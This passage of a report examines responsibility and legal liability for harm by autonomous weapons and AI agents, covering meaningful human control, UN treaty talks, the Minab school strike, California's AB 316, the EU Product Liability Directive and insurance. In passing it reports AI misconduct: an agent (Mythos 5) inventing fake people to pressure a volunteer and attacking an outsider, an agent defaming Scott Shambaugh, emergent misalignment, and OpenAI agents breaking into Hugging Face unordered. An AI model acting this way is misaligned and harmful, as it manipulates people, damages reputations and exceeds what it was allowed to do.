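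### Sharing responsibility and accepting it in advance

Many people contribute to an autonomous attack, including the engineers, the testers, the official who approved the purchase and the officer who launched the weapon. They can share responsibility, as McGee and Tesla did. But small mistakes by ten people may together kill a hundred civilians. Each person deserves mild blame, and the total can seem far too little for the result. A court can divide compensation by percentage much more easily than it can divide guilt.

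Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, even without any other causal link to it.

A defence minister who signed a promise to answer for what autonomous weapons do could be made to explain a bad strike and resign over it. It is less clear that the minister would be guilty, because a promise can create a duty to answer for an event but cannot make careful conduct wrong. The best argument for such a promise may be that it would give the minister a strong incentive to have the weapons tested first.

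These proposals work for some kinds of responsibility but not others. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds, each of which can have its own gap. Matthias's argument concerns only the first, culpability. The table applies all four to an autonomous weapon that kills civilians and adds the duty to compensate.

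| Kind of responsibility | What it would mean after the strike | Could it survive if nobody foresaw the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone deserves blame or punishment | Only if someone should have foreseen it |
| Moral accountability | The people involved explain their conduct to those they harmed | Yes, if they kept records and understood the weapon |
| Public accountability | Officials explain the decision to a parliament or court | Yes, unless the government keeps the facts secret |
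| Active responsibility | Designers and officers work to prevent the next failure | Yes |
| Compensation | The state or the manufacturer pays | Yes, where the law does not require proof of carelessness |

Only the first row depends directly on foresight. An opaque weapon can still undermine the second and third rows, because an officer who does not know why the weapon fired can explain the decision to launch it but not the choice of target.

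In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies, much as people adjust what they expect of one another. He is right that the practice can change, but that is little comfort to the victims of a strike that happens before it does.

More recently, philosophers have asked whether they have all been arguing about the same thing. Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to older disputes about what responsibility is, rather than to anything new in the machines. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What Responsibility Gaps Are and What They Should Be*, calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and splits it into "epistemic" and "normative" gaps. Roughly, in an epistemic gap people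 cannot find out who is responsible, and in a normative gap nobody is responsible though somebody should be. The attack on Scott Shambaugh left an epistemic gap because the operator stayed anonymous afterwards.

Two objections remain after these replies. A careful person can cause terrible harm through a machine and deserve no blame, though this also happens without AI. And the law of war crimes may have no suitable charge for someone who knowingly took a risk. Neither objection supports Sparrow's conclusion that every use of an autonomous weapon is wrong, but the second is a reason to change the law before armies rely on such weapons.

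### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments want to prevent the responsibility gap by requiring "meaningful human control" over weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told a UN meeting in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with such control. The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. A soldier who approves a target every few seconds without looking at it has some control over the weapon, but few people would call that control meaningful.

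Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a definition with two conditions:

- Tracking. The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If soldiers should not attack a vehicle carrying wounded people, the weapon should hold its fire when it meets one.
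- Tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A buried landmine meets the second condition but not the first. The soldier who lays it knows exactly how it works, but it will explode under a child just as it would under an enemy. A drone with a neural network might have the opposite fault, distinguishing soldiers from children very well while nobody in the army understands when it will stop doing so.

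The definition does not require anyone to approve each shot or predict each target. An officer could meet it while using a weapon that attacks only radar stations in an empty desert, if the officer understood the weapon and had good evidence that nothing else there would set it off. A human decision also does not guarantee control, because a person who approves a strike based on false information is not responding to the facts that matter.

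Tracking is difficult to verify. A tester can show that a weapon held its fire in 1,000 simulated encounters with ambulances, but has to infer what it will do when an ambulance is covered in mud. That inference can fail for weapons as it did for Mythos 5. Meaningful human control therefore still requires predicting how the weapon will respond, though not exactly what it will do.

### The Red Cross proposal to ban unpredictable weapons

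In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed making predictability a legal requirement for autonomous weapons. In its *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it called for bans on those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" and those that target people, and for limits on the rest.

The ICRC accepted that the user of any autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or precisely when and where. Its proposed ban concerns effects. It follows from duties that already bind the people who plan an attack:

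1. They must direct attacks only at military targets, so they need to know what kinds of object will trigger the weapon.
2. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They cannot make that comparison without a forecast of the harm.
3. They must take precautions, and must call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. That requires them to notice in time and to be able to stop the weapon.

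Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. The law therefore required attackers to foresee the effects of their weapons long before AI. If an officer could not have known what a weapon would do, that was a reason not to launch it.

The ICRC would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks, much as an automated vehicle is limited to certain operating conditions. If a weapon searches one square kilometre for ten minutes, an officer has a fair chance of knowing what is there. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for a day covers 100 times the area for 144 times as long, and a school bus may enter that area after the officer has checked it.

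Russia is among the governments that oppose new rules on autonomous weapons. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully covers these weapons, that he saw no convincing case for further prohibitions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records his remarks.

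Even if existing law already forbids weapons with uncontrollable effects, a ban could add something, because the existing rule leaves each army to decide how much foresight is enough. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law. The argument about reducing harm is better, since a weapon that identifies tanks more accurately than a frightened soldier could save lives. But that is an argument for predictable autonomous weapons, which the proposed ban would allow unless they targeted people.

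The word "sufficiently" is a weakness in the ICRC's wording because it sets no error rate and does not specify who must be able to make the prediction. A manufacturer with years of test data might predict a weapon's behavior well, while the sergeant who launches it cannot. The purpose of the rule suggests that the sergeant, or the officer giving the order, should be able to predict it.

### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

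Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. They gave the drafting to a group of governmental experts.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, contained a version of the ICRC's rule. It would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. It would also have states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings without human intervention, including by learning during use. That would rule out the kind of machine Matthias had in mind, at least if it could make important changes on its own.

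The draft addressed the responsibility gap by stating that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that people remain accountable for their decisions about the weapons. This is a sensible legal rule because it stops people from excusing themselves by blaming the machine. But it cannot make a person who had no real control blameworthy, and an army could use it to shift the blame onto a junior officer.

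The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to its chair, the report covers human judgment and control, accountability, and measures to ensure that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

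States also agreed to the words without agreeing on what they required. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said shortly before the adoption that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. She also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

By then, many countries supported some kind of rule. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject. Seven countries had proposed negotiating a draft treaty within a year, and the Peruvian ambassador chairing the CCW committee suggested two years.

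The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia raised procedural objections, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

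The ICRC's law blog has since returned to the narrower goal of prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. Its post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) calls that ban urgent. This ban has a practical advantage over one on unpredictable weapons, because inspectors could often tell what a weapon is designed to attack without agreeing on how predictable it is.

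### The Minab school strike

The strike that destroyed part of a school in Minab, Iran, shows that people can dispute accountability even when no autonomous weapon is involved. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reports put the number of children killed at more than 120.

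The American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general outside the chain of command, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published findings that would confirm this.

Press accounts attribute the mistake largely to outdated information. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

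If these accounts are right, the failure was foreseeable, because anyone who knows that a target list contains old entries can predict that some will be wrong. The people who maintained the record could have known more, and whoever approved the strike could have asked for a recent photograph. Unpredictable AI would then explain little of the failure, though too much confidence in a recommendation may have contributed.

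The case also tests the two conditions for meaningful human control. A human decision would have failed the tracking condition if the person deciding didn't know the most important fact, that children were in the building. Speed makes that more likely. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Several teams may have worked at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

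Secrecy is a more obvious obstacle to accountability here than autonomy. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had not released the results when CNN reported on delays that summer. Newsweek reported that the results were still unpublished in late November. Investigators may know who approved the target and what that person had seen, but the families do not. The same gap in public accountability could follow a strike with a perfectly predictable weapon.

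The military has changed its procedures without officially acknowledging responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its targeting rules and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. A second system could catch a mistake like the one in Minab if it examined recent images of the site, but not if it relied on the same outdated record.

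## How law treats unforeseen harm: California's AB 316 and the EU Product Liability Directive

A civil court can order a company to compensate a victim without deciding whether anyone deserves blame in the sense Matthias and Sparrow meant. Whether the company must pay for an unexpected harm depends on the kind of claim. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the company was careless and that a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm. In a defective-product claim, the victim often has to show only that the product was not safe enough and that this caused the harm.

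Two recent laws apply these ideas to AI. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A European Union directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes software developers liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof that the developers were careless.

### How much a defendant has to foresee

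The leading British case on unexpected accidents is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, during a tea break. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, its paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of them, aged eight, was severely burned. Anyone could have predicted that a child might burn himself on a lamp, but hardly anyone would have predicted an explosion. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the Post Office liable anyway. Lord Reid reasoned that the accident came from "a known source of danger", and that its unforeseeable course was no defence.

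England's Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A worker knocked a cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical change in the cover made the liquid erupt and burn a man nearby. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. If they had described the danger as "burns from the hot liquid", the company would probably have lost.

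California's courts tend to use the broad description. In *Bigbee v Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver's car left the road and hit a man in a phone booth. The man said the door had jammed as he tried to escape. The state's supreme court held that only the general character of the event had to be foreseeable, and left a jury to decide whether it was.

The same choice of description arises with AI systems. A victim's lawyer will want the broad version and the company's lawyer the narrow one.

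| Incident | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in the AISI test | An agent with hacking tasks and an open internet connection attacks an outsider | An agent invents fake people to press a volunteer into approving its code |
| The attack on Scott Shambaugh | An agent that publishes without review defames somebody | An agent accuses a volunteer of prejudice because he rejected its code |
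| Emergent misalignment | A model trained on harmful examples behaves harmfully elsewhere | A model trained on insecure code recommends enslaving humans |

The broad descriptions in the first two rows were foreseeable with a few minutes' thought about the arrangement. The third is harder because the result surprised even specialists before February 2025. A description can also be too broad. If the description is only "an AI system does something unexpected and somebody suffers", every harm is foreseeable and the test no longer separates careful companies from careless ones. Courts need a description between these extremes, usually one that names the kind of failure rather than the exact action.

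Foreseeability also affects how much care a company has to take. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying a customer's records, worth $2 million. The expected loss is $2,000, so a company that leaves out a $500 safeguard is careless. But the probability used in this calculation is the one a reasonable company could have estimated beforehand. If no reasonable test would have revealed the danger, a court may treat the probability as close to zero and excuse the company. Better forecasting therefore raises the legal standard developers must meet, because it lets them estimate risks they otherwise couldn't.

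### Deterministic code and trades nobody expected

A program can be fully predictable in principle and still produce unexpected results. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a trading program that B2C2 ran on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The program always produced the same orders from the same inputs. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to be used if the exchange had too few orders from other traders.

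In April 2017 the exchange Quoine failed to update some login details, so its software stopped bringing in prices from other exchanges. Quoine ran short of orders and forced some customers to close their positions, and B2C2's program sold them ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because any trader who saw those prices would have known that the buyers were making a mistake, but no person had seen them. The majority considered what Boonen knew and believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had not chosen the fallback price to exploit a mistake of this kind, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

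This was a contract dispute, and the outcome depended on what someone actually knew rather than what a reasonable person should have foreseen. It is still a useful precedent because the court focused on the person who wrote the machine's rules, not on the machine. This approach works less well for a trained model. Boonen could explain why he chose the number 10, but no engineer at an AI company chose the rule that led a model to a particular decision. A court would learn more by asking what the company's tests had revealed and which tests it had skipped.

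### The defence that AB 316 removes

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore applies to a company that builds a model, a company that fine-tunes it and a customer who uses it.

*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no defendant who had yet used the argument successfully. Its example of a failed attempt involved Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral at full fare and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected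 this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

Since Air Canada lost without any such law, AB 316 mostly bars an argument that judges were already unlikely to accept. It may matter more with juries. Rane cites a study of human-robot teams in which people tended to hold the robot more accountable, and its human teammate less, when the robot made an unexpected move. A defendant in California can no longer openly appeal to that tendency.

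The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The final law expressly lets defendants present evidence on all three. The committee noted that plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case.

AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that it is not responsible because its agent acted on its own, but does not settle who pays for a harm that no reasonable person could have foreseen. The developer can still use the same facts to defend itself against a negligence claim, for example by calling an engineer to testify that the behaviour never appeared in 50,000 tests and that no reasonable developer would have expected it. If the jury believes the engineer, the claim fails and the victim bears the loss.

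Judges will also have to decide which arguments the ban covers. A developer might argue that an agent's unexpected choice broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the injury. This is formally an argument about causation, but it is very close to the barred defence. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported in September that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

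Victims in California may also be able to sue under strict product liability, which the state's courts have applied to manufacturers of defective products since 1963. The courts developed that rule for physical goods, and how far it covers software is unsettled. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed some product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed.

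### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. AI developers count as manufacturers, as do companies that sell someone else's system under their own name. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

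Under the EU directive, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and any ability it has to keep learning after its release.

The directive opens with recitals, which explain its purpose and guide judges but are not binding. According to one recital, a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the resulting harm. This directly answers Matthias, because a company that sells a learning elevator cannot escape liability by showing that the elevator learned the dangerous behaviour after the sale. The executive who missed his meeting would still get no compensation,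 because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

Another recital treats a machinery user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable. A driver who reaches for a dropped phone, as George McGee did in his Tesla, fits that description quite well. A manufacturer also cannot make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect in the manual.

Victims of complex products often cannot prove what went wrong inside them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case. It must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

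- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

In the last situation, the court can also presume the causal link. The recitals give the example of a victim who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, and add that the victim doesn't have to explain why the system is hard to understand. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a defect caused an injury at 60%. In a country whose courts normally require something close to certainty, the victim would have lost. With the presumption, the victim wins unless the manufacturer can rebut it. The difficulty of explaining the system then falls on the company that built it, which is better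 placed to investigate it.

### The state-of-knowledge defence

The directive does allow one defence based on unforeseeability, which lawyers call the development risk defence. A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

This is much harder than defending a negligence claim. The manufacturer has the burden of proof, and the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the manufacturer knew. This standard comes fairly close to the demanding liability test in the Predictable AI proposal.

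Under the directive, the relevant knowledge also includes what becomes known after release, for as long as the developer can still update the software and so keeps control of it. If researchers publish a new kind of failure in March, a developer running a vulnerable model in the cloud probably cannot claim the defect was undiscoverable when it injures someone in June.

The manufacturer also has to show that the defect was undiscoverable, which is different from showing that nobody could predict a particular failure. An English judge drew this distinction under the old European rules in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that its agent deletes the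 wrong files once in 10,000 runs could not use the defence on the ground that it cannot predict which run will fail. The victim would still have to show that such an agent is defective, since people may not be entitled to expect perfection.

The hardest cases are failures nobody had thought to look for. Emergent misalignment was such a failure until Jan Betley's team published its experiment, though anyone who could fine-tune a model could have run the same test. If "could be discovered" means that the necessary methods existed, the defence would fail even though the world's experts were surprised. If it means that someone had a reason to look, the defence might succeed. The directive's wording does not clearly settle which meaning applies, and the answer will determine how often AI companies can use the defence.

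National law can remove this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

### National laws at the deadline

Many member states were late in writing the directive into national law. Around August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken only first steps, and five with no known progress.

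Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (*Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

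The delay affects victims because an EU directive generally does not bind private companies until a country passes its own law to implement it. An Austrian injured by new software in mid-December may have to rely on the older rules, or sue the state for acting too late.

### One act by an AI agent under both laws

Suppose Maria pays a company for an AI agent that manages her home, and asks it to reduce her electricity bill. One night, the agent switches off a smart plug that it classifies as unused. The plug powers the oxygen machine her father uses while he sleeps, and he spends a week in hospital. The plug also powers a small home server, and the loss of power destroys the only copies of the family's photographs and Maria's business accounts. Without the accounts, she misses a deadline and loses a contract worth €5,000.

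Her father sues the company. The table compares a negligence claim in California with a claim in a member state that has adopted the directive and kept the development risk defence.

| Issue in the father's claim | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The company blames the agent's own decision | AB 316 bars this defence | This is not a defence |
| The company calls the harm unforeseeable | The claim fails if the jury agrees | The company must prove that no one could have discovered the defect |
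| Maria had labelled the plug "spare" | The jury can give her part of the blame | Her mistake does not reduce her father's compensation |
| Nobody can explain why the agent chose that plug | Her father must still prove carelessness and causation | The court can presume a defect and a causal link if they are likely |

Her father would probably win under either law. Anyone designing an agent that can cut the power in a home should consider medical equipment, and a California jury does not need to find that the company foresaw the harm involving this particular plug.

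The results differ more if the failure is stranger. The agent might have recognised the oxygen machine correctly, and protected such machines in every test, but switched it off because of a training effect that researchers had not yet discovered. A jury in California could decide that the company had taken reasonable care, and in that case her father would get nothing for negligence. In the European Union he would win unless the company proved that the most advanced knowledge could not have revealed the defect. In Finland, the company could not use that defence.

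Maria's losses show how narrow the directive is. She could claim for the photographs, but not for the business accounts, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover the lost contract either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive also excludes money lost through an agent. It adds that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses themselves.

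The directive would also have done little for the two people affected by OpenClaw agents in February. Summer Yue used a free, open-source program, and if she could restore her email from the trash at no cost, she suffered no material loss. Scott Shambaugh suffered damage to his reputation, which is not on the directive's list.

The European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped victims of AI in fault-based claims, which cover some harms that product liability does not. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies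 develop and sell AI, and fines paid to regulators do not compensate victims.

### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Under a negligence rule, a developer may be better off not knowing how its system fails. Rane calls this the "foreseeability paradox". Ordinary people cannot anticipate harmful AI behaviour, because they expect a system that talks like a person to make the mistakes a person would. Developers could anticipate more of it with enough time and money, but they have little incentive to look for it or to publish what they find.

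Suppose a system has a fault that will cause $1 million of harm. A $200,000 test would reveal the fault, and a repair would cost $100,000. If a court would call the fault unforeseeable without the test, a developer who skips the test pays nothing, while one who tests and repairs the system spends $300,000. The developer therefore loses money by testing, even though the test and repair would save society $700,000.

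Under negligence law, a court can decide that a reasonable developer would have run a test that the defendant skipped. But the victim first has to find out that the test existed and that the defendant didn't run it, and the defendant holds most of that information.

Besides her presumption against using AI where it could seriously harm people, Rane proposes others that developers could rebut. Courts would start from the view that AI behaviour is unlike human behaviour and less predictable, and regulators would assume that users will mistakenly credit AI with human understanding. Rane also suggests what a court should ask about a developer's evidence:

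- Did the tests represent the ways people really use the system?
- Did the developer leave out embarrassing results?
- Who supplied the test data, and can outsiders examine it?
- Can a person override the system's decisions?

These practical questions would have been useful in several cases. For example, Summer Yue's weeks of using her agent on a small inbox did not represent how she later used it.

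Rane's evidence includes an incorrect claim that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish tests of how their systems could go wrong. All three publish "system cards" or similar reports on new models, and Anthropic published its own assessment of the Mythos 5 attack. Customers, regulators or their own staff therefore give developers some incentive to disclose failures. But developers still choose most of the tests and decide what to publish, so the imbalance of information that concerns Rane remains.

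Her treatment of warnings is also questionable. She suggests that a self-driving car company might reduce its own responsibility by sharing data on its cars' trouble with pedestrians, because this would make the danger more foreseeable to others. That rewards openness, but it doesn't make a pedestrian who has never read the data any safer. The European rule that warnings cannot excuse a defect protects that pedestrian better.

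Rane also proposes that courts treat AI behaviour as "foreseeably unforeseeable". Taken literally, this describes harm as broadly as possible, so almost any AI failure would count as foreseeable. A developer could then avoid liability only by proving that it had tested thoroughly, which would bring her proposal close to strict liability.

### The case for strict liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability. He says courts should treat the training and use of the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting with explosives. A company that blasts rock must pay for the damage it causes even if it takes every reasonable precaution. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) makes a similar argument,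 on the grounds that advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that no one can fully remove.

Strict liability removes the paradox in the earlier example. A developer who skips the $200,000 test pays $1 million for the harm, so testing and repair are cheaper. The victim does not have to identify the missing test, and a jury does not have to judge whether the developer's testing was good enough.

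Rane's approach has the advantage of requiring developers to reveal what they know before anyone is hurt. A strictly liable company might find a fault, settle quietly with its victims and never publish anything. But under Rane's approach, a developer who has tested well may not have to pay for an undiscovered fault, which leaves the loss with a victim who had even less chance of discovering the fault. Legislators could combine the two by making developers strictly liable for compensation and separately requiring them to publish their tests.

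Foreseeability can still matter under strict liability. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Washington's supreme court refused to apply strict liability because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for its effect on mink. An AI company could similarly argue that a strange harm was not the kind that makes AI abnormally dangerous. Weil's proposal would therefore need a broad account of AI's dangers that includes unpredictable behaviour itself.

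The idea gained political support in 2026. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that such a rule might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies to move into their customers' businesses.

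Liability is a serious worry for open-source AI because a company that runs its model in the cloud can repair it, monitor it and charge enough to cover expected claims, while someone who publishes a model for download can do none of this once copies are out. Europe's exemption for non-commercial software protects those developers, but it leaves people harmed by their software without a product liability claim.

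Strict liability could also discourage useful products. Suppose a medical AI system brings patients $100 million in benefits and causes $20 million in harm, while its developer earns $15 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would withdraw the system, and society would lose a net benefit of $80 million. The developer could raise its prices instead, since patients who gain so much should be willing to pay more. This works less well when most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay, such as those who avoid catching a disease because the system diagnosed someone else in time.

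A company can also cause more harm than it can pay for. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion in damage, $90 billion remains unpaid, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, and requiring insurance.

Suppose that $100 billion disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, which makes the expected cost of the unpaid part $9 million. If a smaller accident with the same cause has a one in 100 chance, a court would have to add $900 million in punitive damages for that accident to make the company take the full risk into account. But if the chance of the disaster is one in 1,000, the right figure is $9 billion. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so courts would have to base these damages on a very uncertain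 prediction.

### Whether insurers can price AI harm

Insurers have to predict how often things go wrong, so their behaviour is some evidence of whether AI harms are predictable enough to price. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, told the newspaper that language models were "too much of a black box".

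Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also released optional generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from January 2026. By August, Reed Smith was advising companies to check whether their insurance covered the harms in the new European rules, including data loss and psychological injury, and to look closely at the exclusions.

Insurers' main difficulty may be that AI failures can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million, and the total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million. But suppose all the companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs every one of them $1 million. The average loss is still $100 million a year,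 but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. To price this risk, the insurer needs to know both how often failures happen and how likely they are to happen together.

Using several models helps only if they fail in different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* found that rival companies' models can share a weakness, so an insurer could not assume that those companies' customers would have independent losses.

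Other insurers do sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out if a system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. These policies cover one system's measured performance, which is much easier to insure than every harm an agent might cause.

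Insurers' AI exclusions suggest that they do not want to take on an unknown amount of AI risk at no extra charge. The exclusions are weak evidence that nobody can price AI harm, because insurers may exclude a risk from general policies so they can sell cover for it separately, with its own price and limits. In the 2010s, for example, insurers removed many data breaches from general policies while a separate market for cyber insurance grew.

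The new European directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance. Member states may set up funds for victims who win a claim against an insolvent company. The European Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on how the directive is working, including whether companies can get product liability insurance.

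## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. No person had ordered the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues both that its models behave unpredictably and that the attack was foreseeable. A California court may soon have to decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen it.

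Most of the known facts come from two accounts published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives an outside view. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### How the attack unfolded

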